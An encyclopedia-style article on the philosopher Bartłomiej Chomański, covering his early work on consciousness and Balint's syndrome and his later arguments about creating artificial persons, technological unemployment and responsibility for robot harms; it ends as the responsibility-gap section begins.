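# Bartłomiej Chomański: career and work on the ethics of artificial intelligence

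## Education, academic posts and early research on consciousness

Bartłomiej Chomański is a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland, who writes on the ethics of artificial intelligence, robots and online platforms. He publishes as both Bartek Chomanski and Bartlomiej Chomanski, without the accent. He trained in the philosophy of mind, and his first publications concern perception, moods and the unity of consciousness. Since about 2019 he has mostly worked on practical questions: whether people may build machines with the moral standing of human beings, who should be held responsible for the harm autonomous machines cause, how to respond when automation destroys jobs, and whether governments have good grounds for regulating technology companies and online speech. He is usually skeptical of such regulation.

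### Education and posts

In an interview with the Rotman Institute of Philosophy at Western University in London, Ontario, Chomański said that his first degree was in general humanities. He liked philosophy because the same style of thinking applied to so many topics, "from politics to consciousness". He went on to take a master's and a doctorate in philosophy, focusing on philosophy of mind and applied ethics. He did not say where he took his first degree or his master's, and the public record of his career does not show where.

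Chomański received a doctorate from the University of Miami in May 2016. Elijah Chudnoff supervised it, and Berit Brogaard, Mark Rowlands and Tim Bayne sat on the committee. Chomański later co-wrote two works on perception and consciousness with Brogaard and a 2018 paper with Chudnoff on how perception justifies belief, which is listed in Chudnoff's *Curriculum Vitae*.

By 2017 Chomanski was giving his address as the Department of Philosophy and Religion at Northeastern University in Boston. He also taught there, and in *Massive Technological Unemployment Without Redistribution* (2019) he thanks the students in his Northeastern course "Technology and Human Values". His job title and the dates of the post are not on record. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy's announcement *Three Postdoctoral Associates in Philosophy Focus on AI* mentions no post between his Miami doctorate and his arrival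 in Canada in the fall of 2019.

Western's Faculty of Science, Faculty of Engineering and Rotman Institute jointly funded his postdoctoral fellowship. He started a reading group on AI and, in his second year, co-taught two courses. "Ethical and Societal Implications of AI", a graduate philosophy course, covered topics from algorithmic bias and deepfakes to autonomous weapons and machine consciousness. "Artificial Intelligence and Society: Ethical and Legal Challenges" was a computer science course with teachers from the law school and guest speakers from the City of London and the Royal Bank of Canada. The bank had also given Western $3 million, part of which paid for new courses, according to Western News' *Philosophers focus on AI ethics* (2021). Chomanski told the newspaper that students often arrive thinking technology is either good for humanity or mostly bad, and that he wanted them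 to leave with a subtler view.

Chomański was a postdoctoral fellow at the Rotman Institute of Philosophy from 2019 to 2021, according to the institute's list *Former Postdoctoral Fellows*. The list gives his next post as *adjunkt*, a Polish rank close to assistant professor, at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. It doesn't say when he started there, but a start before September 2021 is unlikely because Western News described him as still teaching in Canada that month. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, now includes his papers on its page *Adam Mickiewicz University Department of Philosophy*.

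In Poznań he became principal investigator on a grant from the National Science Centre (NCN), the Polish state's funder of basic research. The project, *Political irrationality, social media, and the ethics of misinformation* (registration number 2022/47/D/HS1/01110), is about whether governments have good reasons to regulate political misinformation. NCN's official description does not list the funding scheme, dates or budget.

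### One space for one mind

Chomanski's dissertation, *The Spatial Structure of Unified Consciousness* (2016), is about whether anything more basic explains the phenomenal unity of consciousness, the philosophical term for the way a person's experiences are had together. For example, a lecturer sees rows of listeners, hears the lecture, feels the floor underfoot and senses a headache coming. There is something it is like to have all these experiences at once, but nothing it is like to have the lecturer's headache together with what a listener in the third row hears.

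On Chomanski's reading, the philosopher Barry Dainton thinks that nothing explains the unity of experiences. Bayne, the committee member from outside Miami, explains it by saying that two experiences are unified when both are parts of the subject's total experience at that moment. Chomanski accepts this but adds that unified experiences must also present things as lying in one common space, a requirement that Bayne and most others in the field had considered and rejected.

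He argues that any experience with a spatial character represents space as single and unitary, and that every experience has a spatial character. If both claims are true, no one can have unified experiences of two unconnected spaces. The proposal has some appeal because it explains why consciousness comes with a point of view and matches the way the world seems to most people. It is also less cognitively demanding than Sydney Shoemaker's suggestion that unity is partly a matter of beliefs forming one conception of the world, a condition that infants and many animals probably don't meet.

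The second step is harder to defend because a single experience with no spatial character would refute it. Chomański considers the likely exceptions, arguing that imagined scenes, remembered scenes and afterimages all present places that bear some relation to the places a person is currently seeing. Thoughts also seem to happen somewhere, typically in the head. Here he draws on the literature on schizophrenia, including thought broadcast, in which patients feel that their thoughts escape into the outside world. He treats a mood as a pattern of changes in other experiences rather than a separate experience that must be unified with the rest.

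These defenses are not equally strong. For thoughts, Chomanski claims only that the spatial view is the more reasonable starting position. His general conclusion about consciousness therefore depends partly on who has the burden of proof, and his argument does not yet force a reader who finds no location in the thought that seven is prime to change their mind.

### Seeing a thing without seeing where it is

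The dissertation also discusses a patient researchers call RM. Two strokes had damaged both of RM's parietal lobes and left him with Balint's syndrome. He saw only one object at a time, had trouble shifting his gaze, and could not reach accurately for what he saw. Chomanski (2017) devoted a separate paper to the case, *Balint's Syndrome, Visual Motion Perception, and Awareness of Space*, which the journal *Erkenntnis* printed in 2018.

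The case matters because Kant, Wittgenstein and perhaps Husserl held that nobody can see an object without seeing the space it is in, on the ground that nobody can imagine doing so. In 2012 the philosopher John Schwenkler argued that RM was a counterexample, because he saw shapes that did not appear to be in space at all. RM was right about 70% of the time when he had to say whether a target was at the top, bottom or center of a display (or at the left, right or center), but only about half the time, no better than chance, when he had to say where an X lay in relation to an O. He could tell an A from a T but not whether the letter was upside down, and he protested that he could see a word and still not locate it. Craig French offered a milder reading, that RM saw the space an object filled but none of the space around it.

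Chomanski answered Schwenkler with an analogy in an earlier online version of the argument, *Visual Spatial Awareness Probably Requires Visual Awareness of Space*. Someone who hears on the radio that a bear is outside cannot say where it is, but still thinks of it as being somewhere. RM may likewise have seen objects as being somewhere without seeing where. The point is fair, but it shows only that Schwenkler's conclusion does not follow from the data. The journal paper makes a more ambitious objection about motion.

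RM probably did see motion, though often wrongly. He frequently complained, without prompting, that stationary letters were drifting around the screen, and waving a hand was a good way to get his attention. The brain area most responsible for perceiving motion was also intact. Formal tests seem to suggest that he couldn't see motion. In one, RM had to track one of two identical moving objects and then say whether the object that flashed at the end was the one he had been following. He almost always said yes. In another, he was close to chance at saying which of two letters had moved. Chomański replies that anyone who sees only one object at a time would fail the first test, however well they perceived motion. In the second, RM may have attributed the movement of one letter to the other, a mistake he often made.

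Chomanski bases his claim that seeing motion requires seeing space on how the visual system detects movement. The system compares neighboring places at slightly different times, and it pools the signals that belong to one object while keeping them apart from the background. It also distinguishes a moving object from a change in lighting, which it can do only because a lighting change affects the whole scene at once. All of this requires information from places where the object is not, so Chomanski infers that a person who consciously sees an object move also has some awareness of a background.

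That inference is the weakest step in the paper's argument. The brain processes much that never reaches awareness, and Chomański cites experiments in which people get a motion aftereffect (stationary things seem to move after exposure to moving ones) from stimuli they did not consciously see. He answers that such stimuli do not produce the aftereffect when it depends on high-level detectors, which represent whole moving objects. RM reported moving houses and cars, so his high-level detectors were probably at work, which is decent evidence that he was aware of motion. Chomański's only support for the further claim that RM was aware of a background is that the same system handles both signals together, and one can accept this and still doubt that both reach consciousness.

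If the objection stands, a defender of Schwenkler could say that RM saw a motionless object and had a non-visual hunch that something was moving. Chomański thinks this reply gives up too much. Both sides had agreed to treat RM's reports as evidence of what his experience was like, and anyone who sets aside his reports of motion has no principled reason to trust his reports of location, which Schwenkler needs. French's view requires a smaller repair. If the space RM sees extends slightly past the edges of the object, the object has room to move. This margin would also explain why RM was better at placing a target on the screen than at placing it relative to a second object, since he could see a little of the background but never saw the second object at the same time.

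The repair creates a new difficulty, because someone who sees a margin around a letter should be able to tell which way up the letter is. Chomański answers by citing experiments on people with normal sight. They can say whether a picture contains an animal even when it appears 51.5 degrees from the center of gaze. In a separate experiment, people judged the orientation of a stimulus no better than chance at only eight degrees. People can evidently recognize a thing without seeing its orientation, and nobody would say that things in the corner of the eye seem to have no location.

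Chomanski also considers an explanation based on what happens when a person presses on the side of an eyeball. The whole scene shifts, with no background for it to shift against. If RM's whole scene consisted of one object, he may have meant this kind of shift when he spoke of movement. Chomanski rejects the explanation because the sensation requires some sense of how visible things lie in relation to one's own body, which RM appeared to lack. This reply fits poorly with the earlier version of the argument, where Chomanski cited experiments in which RM named the direction of a light well above chance, and took this as a sign that RM did see things in relation to himself. RM's symptoms came and went over the years, so each claim may be true of a different period. Still, the eyeball explanation is stronger than Chomanski suggests in the journal paper.

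Chomański concludes that RM kept some awareness of the space around the things he saw, and that RM's case gives no reason to abandon the old claim. He agrees with Schwenkler that experiments could refute the claim, and he does not defend it by reasoning alone.

### Is consciousness a matter of integration?

Many scientists and philosophers believe that consciousness has to do with the way a brain brings information together. Brogaard, Dimitria Gatzia and Chomański examine three prominent theories of this type in "Consciousness and information integration", published in the journal *Synthese* in 2021.

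The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's information integration theory (IIT) ties consciousness to the information that a system carries as a whole, beyond what its parts carry separately. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. According to the philosopher Jesse Prinz's attended intermediate-level theory, representations from the middle stages of perception become conscious when attention makes them available to working memory. These stages come after the brain detects edges and patches of color but before it assigns abstract categories.

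According to the abstract on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, the authors argue that current evidence shows integration to be neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. A case of experience without integration would show that it is not necessary, and a case of integration without experience would show that it is not sufficient. The authors take IIT, unlike its two rivals, to claim that integration is both necessary and sufficient, so a good counterexample of either kind would damage it.

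The 2021 paper is consistent with the dissertation because the two address different questions. In 2016 Chomanski took it as given that a person has experiences and asked what holds them together, while the 2021 paper is about what makes a state conscious at all. A philosopher can think both that unified experiences must share a space and that bringing information together does not create experience.

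### The move to the ethics of technology

The papers that PhilPeople dates to 2017 and 2018 are about moods, mental imagery, perception and RM. In 2019 Chomanski published another on consciousness and two on technology, the paper on unemployment and "What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?". He continued to publish in both fields for the next two years. In 2020 he published a chapter on whether a newly sighted person could recognize by sight the shapes they knew by touch, and a commentary on proposals to ban "moral machines". The *Synthese* paper and one on liability for robots followed in 2021. Almost all the work PhilPeople dates to 2022 or later is on technology, law and politics. A paper on smell and the experience of space is also in the 2022 volume of *Mind & Language*, though the directory dates it to 2020. The directory still lists as forthcoming several papers that journals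 published as early as 2021, so counting only its dated entries understates his later output.

Papers appear in journals some time after they are written, and Chomanski had begun to turn to ethics before he moved to Canada. He was consulting sources for *Massive Technological Unemployment Without Redistribution* in March 2018. Applied ethics had also been half of his graduate training.

The idea of moral status connects Chomanski's work on consciousness with his work on the ethics of AI. A being has moral status when its interests or rights count morally for its own sake. Someone who smashes a hammer may wrong its owner but not the hammer, because the hammer has no moral status. An AI or robot with the moral status of a human adult would be an artificial person. In the Rotman Institute of Philosophy interview, Chomanski classed conscious, human-like robots as "very speculative AI", separate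 from his projects on machines already in use or close to market. Even so, one of his first two papers on technology, "What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?", was about such robots. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that it is unethical to create artificial agents with human-level intelligence and program them to be obedient servants, even though doing so might in some cases bring more benefit than harm.

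## Whether it is wrong to create artificial persons

Five papers that Chomanski published between 2019 and 2023 fit together as one argument, although he wrote them separately and some of the links between them are weaker than others. He argues that building a person who wants to serve is wrong because it expresses a vice in the builder. Building another kind of conscious machine need not be wrong, and the usual arguments against it would also imply that having children is wrong. Whether makers may do it depends on what stops them from abusing their power over the new mind, and under the right rules a firm could even do it for profit. When a maker does act wrongly, criminal law should usually not apply.

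Suppose a firm builds a household assistant that is conscious, is as intelligent as a human adult, and enjoys nothing more than doing what the family it lives with asks.

### The servant who wants to serve

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks such a firm may be doing nothing wrong. In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), he imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can build a person to almost any specification, from metal and plastic or from biological molecules, with a choice of built-in appetites. He considers it wrong to enslave any person, mechanical or human, but the servants he imagines want to do the work and get great satisfaction from it. Their desire to serve is about as strong as a human's desire for food and drink, so they can reflect on it and resist it, but only with effort. It is also hard to say how the firm has harmed the assistant, which would otherwise never have existed.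 Creating someone whose life is worth living doesn't seem to make them worse off, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem.

Mark Walker had argued in 2006 that designing people to serve harms them and interferes with their autonomy. In "What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?" (2019), Chomanski agrees with Walker that it is wrong but grants Petersen much of his case. He allows that artificial servants might do more good than harm, as some economists believe immigrants do. He also allows that they might be fully autonomous, as long as they can reflect on their desires and change them. (On other theories, such as Alfred Mele's, autonomy depends partly on how a person came by their desires, and the servants might fail that test.)

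His objection is to the attitude of the people who build the servant. He borrows from Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense: a manipulative person is too ready to arrange things so that others act as he wants. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Being too ready to orchestrate another person's choices is a vice, and it is wrong to act in a way that expresses it.
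2. Programmers who give a person an overwhelming desire to serve leave that person about one realistic way of life, and they disregard the person's ability to reason about how to live.
3. So it is wrong to program people to serve, even if the servants are happy and autonomous.

The household assistant may therefore have no grounds for complaint. The engineers are at fault because they assumed it was up to them to decide how this person would spend its life. Musiał (2024) points out in *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* that this argument moved the debate from the servant's welfare to the designer's character. The argument also implies that designers can have a manipulative character even if they manipulate no one.

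Chomanski acknowledges two weaknesses in his argument. First, any threshold for how strong the servant's desire to serve must be may be arbitrary, though he thinks it would still be manipulative to build a servant who chose service in 80 cases out of 100. Second, not everyone shares his starting intuition. Many of his students firmly supported building such servants when they first encountered the problem.

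Chomański may also have conceded too much. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants violates their autonomy. Danaher (2019), in *The ethics of designing people*, examines Musiał's earlier adaptation of Jürgen Habermas's case against genetically designing children. On that view, a designer compromises a person's autonomy and equality and turns them into a product. If Bales or Habermas is right, the firm has wronged the assistant itself, which strengthens the case for legal intervention, since a vice that wrongs no one is a weak reason to send anyone to prison.

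### Conscious machines and children

The firm could avoid most or all of Chomanski's objection by giving the assistant ordinary human desires. Some philosophers would still object. Thomas Metzinger, John Basl and Sander Beckers have warned that researchers might accidentally create artificial suffering on an enormous scale. Engineers make mistakes, and they may be unable to tell when a machine has become conscious or what its experience is like, so the suffering could continue unnoticed. Metzinger favors a ban on research into artificial consciousness, while Basl proposes milder precautions. Chomanski's own work on theories of consciousness offers no simple test that would remove the worry.

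In *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomański (2021) asks whether people who argue this way must also accept anti-natalism, the view that bringing new people into existence is morally wrong or at least suspect. He examines three arguments against creating potentially conscious AI and concludes that each, applied consistently, makes procreation morally problematic at best. Parents also create someone who could not consent, who will certainly suffer to some extent and who may suffer terribly, so anyone who condemns the firm for taking that risk needs to explain why parents may take it.

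This does not show that building conscious machines is permissible, since a reader can accept the comparison and condemn both building them and having children. But Chomański adds that even anti-natalists could approve of making some conscious AI. An assistant that could not suffer would be an obvious candidate, because much of the case against human birth rests on the pain in every human life.

Lang has replied that one can oppose creating sentient AI without opposing parenthood. Lang holds that Seana Shiffrin's argument for anti-natalism fails for children but succeeds for AI. Unlike the makers of a sentient AI, parents can reasonably expect that their child will later endorse having been born and will not be deluded in doing so.

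The household assistant is a good test of Lang's reply. It would probably say it was delighted to exist, but the firm designed it to be, so its endorsement is weak evidence about whether its life is good. Lang's distinction looks much weaker for a mind whose values developed in the ordinary human way. Machines also seem to differ from children in the risk of undetected suffering. A parent knows roughly what hurts a baby and can hear it cry, whereas the firm may not know whether the assistant feels anything. Chomański's comparison is therefore more persuasive against objections about consent and the general risks of life than against objections about ignorance.

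### Life at the maker's mercy

A firm might avoid some of that ignorance by copying a mind that already exists. Whole brain emulation would involve scanning a brain in detail and running a software model faithful enough to reproduce its mental life. Its feasibility is disputed. Eric Mandelbaum, for instance, argues that consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of neurons, so that a coarser simulation would lack it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, assumes that emulation has enough chance of success to deserve ethical thought. He also supposes that researchers have found ways to limit suffering, and asks what else could be wrong with making emulated people, or "sims".

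Chomański argues that artificial persons would be extremely vulnerable. He adapts a definition from Nicholas Vrousalis, in which B is vulnerable to A when B lacks something it needs to flourish, only A can provide it, and A is free to withhold it. He treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so B is less vulnerable if there are other independent suppliers, if the need is less important, or if A has less discretion. An emulated household assistant would be very vulnerable by all three measures. Anyone with access to the computer running it could delete it, change its personality or copy it without its knowledge.

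People who fall in love or board a plane choose to be vulnerable, and their friends rarely hold the power of life and death over them. Chomański thinks a sim's position is more like a very small child's, except that a sim could have an adult's mind and remain this vulnerable forever. The objection therefore does not extend to parenthood, because most children outgrow this vulnerability.

To test whether imposing such vulnerability is wrong, he imagines a genie offering a man called Balthasar a bargain. If Balthasar accepts, a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop will become a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child will carry an undetectable device that lets Balthasar alter its moods, intelligence and personality, or kill it, at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept if everyone in his world reliably did what justice requires, but accepting would be monstrous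 if everyone were selfish and cruel. Real people fall in between, so Chomański concludes that the answer depends largely on what others are likely to do with their power.

The makers thus owe a sim mainly protection against themselves and their successors. Chomański considers licenses for makers, monitoring, and punishment for those who exploit sims, but he points out that the officials in charge would be no more virtuous than the makers. Interest groups could capture the licensing body. He cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and others that found no workable way to measure whether research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. Voters could in principle hold such bodies to account, though he doubts they would take the trouble for sims.

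Chomański prefers to protect sims through competition. Sims who could earn money would pay agencies for protection, and rival agencies would have a financial reason to look for mistreated sims, who would be potential customers. Sims might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes. Emulated animals could neither pay for protection nor choose a citizenship, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give the plaintiffs a financial interest in abuse taking place.

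Chomański calls these proposals schematic, and he examines them less strictly than the public institutions. He judges child protection by its record, but the private agencies by an outline of their incentives. He also assumes that a sim can contact an agency. A maker who controls everything the sim sees could prevent that, or could edit the sim to be satisfied with the protection it has.

The obedient assistant poses a worse problem, because competition works only if customers look after their own interests, and the assistant wants above all to please the family it might need protection from. It probably wouldn't switch agencies against the family's wishes. The lawsuits that Chomański proposes for emulated animals would work better for it, even though it is as intelligent as the people suing on its behalf.

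### Making persons for money

*Prudential reasons for designing entitled chatbots* (2025) notes that people cannot build, sell or command a robot with rights as they like, so a company might never develop one. In *If robots are people, can they be made for profit?* (2021), Chomański holds that making such robots for profit could be morally acceptable under suitable institutions.

Musiał's 2024 paper describes the main conditions. Nobody may own an artificial person, and its designers may not give it a desire to cause suffering, a general desire to obey or a craving for a few particular chores. It must be able to learn, criticize its employers, change jobs or stop working altogether, and it must have a life outside work. The firm that trained it would earn its money from a payment by its first employer, as football teams do when a player they trained signs with a first employer. A family could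 hire the household assistant, but the assistant could leave the following month to work in a bookshop.

Musiał thinks this firm would still be manipulative, only less so. It makes money only if its creations want to work, so it designs them to want to. He anticipates the reply that parents shape their children too, and answers that parents can explain and persuade, which respects a child's ability to reason, while a programmer who installs a desire does not. According to Musiał, a creator can avoid being manipulative by installing only the desires that personhood itself requires, or by letting chance select any others, and by leaving the new person able to revise them. A desire to hurt people would then have to be among the possible results, because excluding it would be manipulative, though perhaps justified.

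That last step also causes trouble for the 2019 argument. If preventing a person from wanting to be cruel is already manipulative, manipulativeness is too common to explain what is especially bad about building servants. Chomański can answer that the vice is a matter of excess, and that giving someone with other options a moderate liking for work isn't excessive. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on how strong the desire is, and he admits that he has no principled way to decide how strong is too strong.

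More recent work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, describes a similar conflict. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that developers should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration, and that avoiding both would be extremely hard. Chomanski's argument against creating artificial servants suggests one reason, which is that aligning a person means shaping its desires to suit others. If Musiał is right, even a developer who only rules out dangerous desires acts manipulatively, though with a good excuse.

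The simplest way to avoid the problem is not to build such systems, though Bradley and Saad doubt that this is realistic. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, supports this approach. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, an online forum post, quotes the institute's declaration that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". In his paper on profit, Chomanski would instead allow firms to create persons, provided that those persons are free to leave.

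### Immoral but legal

Suppose the firm ignores this advice and sells the original assistant, which enjoys obeying. In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) accepts that the firm may well be acting immorally but opposes a criminal ban. His simplest argument uses John Stuart Mill's principle that criminal law should only prevent harm to others. If a servant with a life worth living is not harmed by coming into existence, and nobody else is harmed, this principle gives the state no grounds to punish the firm.

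He then argues that a ban would be unjustified even if this argument failed. He describes similar wrongs between human beings and asks whether a private person could use force in response. In one case, a professor who wants an intellectual heir steers a trusting student into graduate school by hiding other careers that would suit her. The professor behaves badly, but it would be outrageous for a bystander to lock him in a utility closet. Chomański infers that it would also be excessive for the state to punish him.

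An obvious objection is that programming someone is more like slipping a mind-control pill into the student's water than giving bad advice. Chomański grants that a violent response to the pill might be justified, but the pill overrides abilities and values that the student already had, while the assistant had none before the programmers started work. He thinks a better comparison is the professor gradually instilling a love of philosophy, for his own purposes, in a freshman with no career plans. The professor would still be acting wrongly, but Clancy would not be justified in locking him up.

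Legal moralists believe that the state may punish some immoral acts even when they harm nobody. Antony Duff, for example, counts serious denials of another person's moral status among these acts. Chomanski responds by imagining a couple who conceive a son, Ronald, only to have a farmhand. They raise him to be obedient but would let him leave. Chomanski thinks that even if they have denied Ronald's moral status, a neighbor may not kidnap him or lock his parents in her barn for a year. He thinks the same holds if the parents use genetic engineering to make Ronald obedient.

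Steven Wall, another moralist, wants the law to promote good character. Chomański points out that servants can be honest, kind and hardworking, so a trade in them might increase the total amount of good character even if it corrupted the programmers. He also considers Joel Feinberg's claim that children have a right to an open future. He replies that not every right calls for police enforcement, and that the state does not prosecute parents who tell a child to be quiet and do homework, even though children have a right to free expression.

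As one exception, Chomański accepts that the law might forbid engineering extreme servility. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe, for example, a servant who would gladly die to spare its owner a 1% risk of death, or burn off its legs to make the owner smile. But people would never agree on whether to draw the line at a servant who would die to spare its owner a 1% loss of welfare, or 10%, or 50%. He therefore suggests a deliberately vague law against a "grossly inadequate" lack of self-respect, which different communities could apply differently. Ordinary household assistants would probably stay legal, but a firm would have trouble knowing in advance which of its models were illegal, which is a serious defect in a criminal law.

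Condemning the firm is consistent with opposing a ban. Most people think it is wrong to humiliate a friend but would not want the police involved. To argue that the state should punish an immoral act, one must also show that the wrong is serious enough to justify force. Chomański also offers other remedies, such as withdrawing public funds, refusing to do business with the wrongdoer and arguing against the practice in public.

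Chomanski's argument depends on his claim that if a private person's violent response would be excessive, so would criminal punishment. He grants harm, vice and even violated rights for the sake of argument, and each time he uses this comparison to reject the ban. The claim seems to rule out too many laws. A neighbor who locked a tax evader in her barn for a year would also act outrageously, yet few people conclude that tax evasion should be legal. Courts, unlike the neighbor, give warning, hear evidence and can impose a fine. Chomanski replies that Clancy's acts would look just as excessive if he were a police chief, and that milder penalties such as losing a license ultimately rest on the threat of violence. But a police chief who uses a utility closet as a jail has skipped the trial. Every law also rests on the threat of violence, including the ban on extreme servility that Chomanski accepts.

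The human cases also differ from the firm's in ways that matter. The professor misleads one student, while a firm could make a million assistants. A ban would mostly work by deterring the firm from making assistants in the first place, whereas the neighbor breaks up an existing family. People who support laws against genetically engineering babies are also unlikely to agree that Ronald's parents should be free to edit him for obedience.

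The argument is weakest if the firm makes its assistant by whole brain emulation. A copy of an adult's brain would have that adult's values, plans and ways of reasoning. To get a contented servant, the firm would have to overwrite them, which is what the mind-control pill does to the student. Chomański doubts whether artificial persons have Feinberg's right to an open future because they lack a character that their makers did not choose, but the copy would have one. By his own standards, a legal ban on turning emulated people into servants is much easier to defend than a ban on building servants from scratch.

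## Automation, lost jobs and responsibility for machines

In *Massive Technological Unemployment Without Redistribution*, Chomański accepts that automation will probably cause massive unemployment. He denies that governments will then need to redistribute wealth on a massive scale, for example through a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

His main opponent is again Mark Walker. Economists usually answer predictions of mass unemployment by pointing out that productivity has risen for two hundred years without putting people out of work for good. Walker replies in *BIG and Technological Unemployment* (2014) that people have historically contributed muscle and brains to production, and that machines now outcompete them at both in many jobs. He considers a basic income guarantee the minimum remedy and proposes a value-added tax to pay for it. Chomański agrees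 with him about the jobs, but argues that there is reason for optimism even if machines become that capable, which some people, such as the economist David Autor, doubt.

### Living without wages

Chomański expects automation to make goods much cheaper, because machines raise productivity and push wages down, letting firms produce more at lower cost. People without a salary might then still be able to buy what they need.

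In an invented example, a household has 6,000 a year once its wages stop, and its needs cost 30,000 at today's prices. Prices must fall by 80% before it can afford what it needs. This assumes that all prices fall together, but housing and land prices may not. If 5,000 of the 30,000 pays for land and that price stays the same, the household has 1,000 left for things that used to cost 25,000, so their prices must fall by 96%. If land costs more than 6,000, no fall in other prices is enough. The example also leaves out where the 6,000 comes from and how the household lives while prices are falling.

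*Scarcity, regulation, and the abundance society*, a 2023 editorial on technologies that make goods plentiful, points out that whether people benefit from cheaper goods depends on whether they also lose their income. A worker who loses a job to automation loses the whole wage, while the price of bread falls only by the part of its cost that automation removes.

Housing is the hardest case. Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, worries about the price of homes and the limited supply of attractive land. Chomański answers that zoning rules are partly responsible for the high prices and that builders can already 3D-print houses. He also mentions floating settlements and a terraformed Mars, which he thinks may be no more fanciful than machines that can do every human job. He concedes that most of his suggestions would do little to increase the supply of attractive land,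 though faster transport would make distant places more appealing. Zoning reform is the most practical of these ideas, but it depends on local politics rather than on automation.

He also expects people to have some time to prepare. Forecasts differ on how many jobs will go and how fast, and he admits it is unclear how sudden is too sudden. Some workers might enhance their abilities to keep up with machines. His evidence that this already works is an anecdotal report that stimulants such as Adderall make healthy workers more productive. But a stimulant will not help someone compete with software that does the same work in a minute.

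Charity would help people who still fell short. If prices halved, the household in the illustration would need 15,000 a year and be 9,000 short, which donors would have to cover. People also volunteer their time, and Chomański uses one study's estimates to value it at roughly three times their cash donations. Volunteers can teach a child or cook a meal, but households would still need money for rent.

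Depending on donors could also limit people's freedom. On the republican view of freedom, defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over them, even if nobody uses it. A donor could attach arbitrary conditions to their aid. Chomański says he cannot answer this worry fully and hopes only to shift the burden of argument onto supporters of basic income. His later paper on emulated people makes the worry harder to dismiss, since a jobless person who relied on a single charity would be vulnerable in the sense he defines there. Competing charities would reduce this vulnerability, but a legal right to an income would remove the donor's discretion altogether.

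Like charity, Walker's plan for a modest basic income would leave enormous inequality and would not by itself replace the sense of purpose people get from work.

### Forecasts and obligations

Chomański claims only that his optimistic forecast is no less likely to come true than the forecasts of mass suffering. This is too weak to show that large-scale redistribution will be unnecessary. If destitution for millions is as likely as a good outcome, most people would want insurance against it.

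*Planning for Mass Unemployment* argues for a "precautionary basic income" as insurance, comparing it to a fire extinguisher. It argues that society should act before mass unemployment becomes likely, because the chance is credible, the outcome would be terrible and the payment is relatively cheap. Chomański could reply that homeowners buy extinguishers with their own money, whereas a basic income uses other people's.

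This objection and the one about disappearing incomes come from works on the same questions, not from replies to Chomański. PhilPapers lists only one work that cites *Massive Technological Unemployment Without Redistribution*, also by Chomański. The index is incomplete, so others may have replied to him.

*Life after work*, an essay by the automation company Mechanize, also predicts that living standards will rise sharply while wages plummet. The company has an obvious interest in presenting automation favorably. But the essay includes government transfers such as pensions and welfare among people's other sources of income, so it supports Chomański's optimism more than his case against redistribution.

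His moral argument is separate from the forecast. Chomański argues that even if the rich would have an obligation to help those whom machines put out of work, as many people think, it does not follow that the state may tax them to make sure they do. He reasons from analogies, a method he credits to Michael Huemer and used again in 2023 against a ban on making artificial persons. To invent a simple case, suppose a wealthy woman knows her neighbor is hungry and can easily afford to buy him dinner, but refuses. She behaves badly, but that does not mean a passer-by may take the money from her purse. From his own case, about two people called Pola and Greta, Chomański draws a conclusion in line with Harry Frankfurt's view that justice requires everyone to have enough rather than the same amount. He accepts that egalitarians may object.

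The comparison is least convincing in an emergency. If the neighbor is starving, many people would forgive the theft, and mass destitution is more like starvation than a missed dinner. The argument also seems to count against the taxes that already pay for unemployment benefits, and many readers will see that as a reason to doubt it. It does little to answer Walker's later defense of basic income, which is based on consequences. To answer that defense, Chomański has to rely on his forecast, since taxing the rich does less good if the jobless would have managed anyway.

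### What the job market can test

*Will AI Lead to Massive Technological Unemployment?* (2026) begins with a rule that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced in April 2025. Teams must show why AI cannot do a job before they ask for more staff. The rule is a sign of how some employers now think about hiring, but one company's rule is weak evidence about total employment, because people whom Shopify does not hire may find work elsewhere.

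*The jobs apocalypse*, a 2026 article, reports that farming's share of England's workforce has fallen since the 16th century without a sudden collapse. It also cites the economist Robert Gordon's finding that since 1300, output per person in the world's most advanced economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year. Similarly slow automation would give people the time to prepare that Chomański expects. But he assumes machines that can replace people at nearly all tasks, while a tractor replaces them at only a few, so the history of farming may be a poor guide to the future he describes.

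Employment figures can show whether mass unemployment is coming and how quickly, but that would test only the premise Chomański shares with Walker, not the optimism that distinguishes his paper. A test of that optimism would have to examine whether people who had lost their wages could still afford food and rent, and whether donors made up the difference. An earlier, more modest test would be whether essentials, including housing, get cheaper where automation pushes wages down.

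### Who pays when a robot does harm

Machines that take over people's work will also cause accidents. Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the gaps*, define a responsibility gap as a case in which the normal conditions for holding people morally responsible for a harm are missing. They distinguish it from a liability gap, which concerns the law. Autonomous machines may create both gaps because their makers cannot predict everything the machines will do. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people want to punish someone for serious harm, but when a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment.

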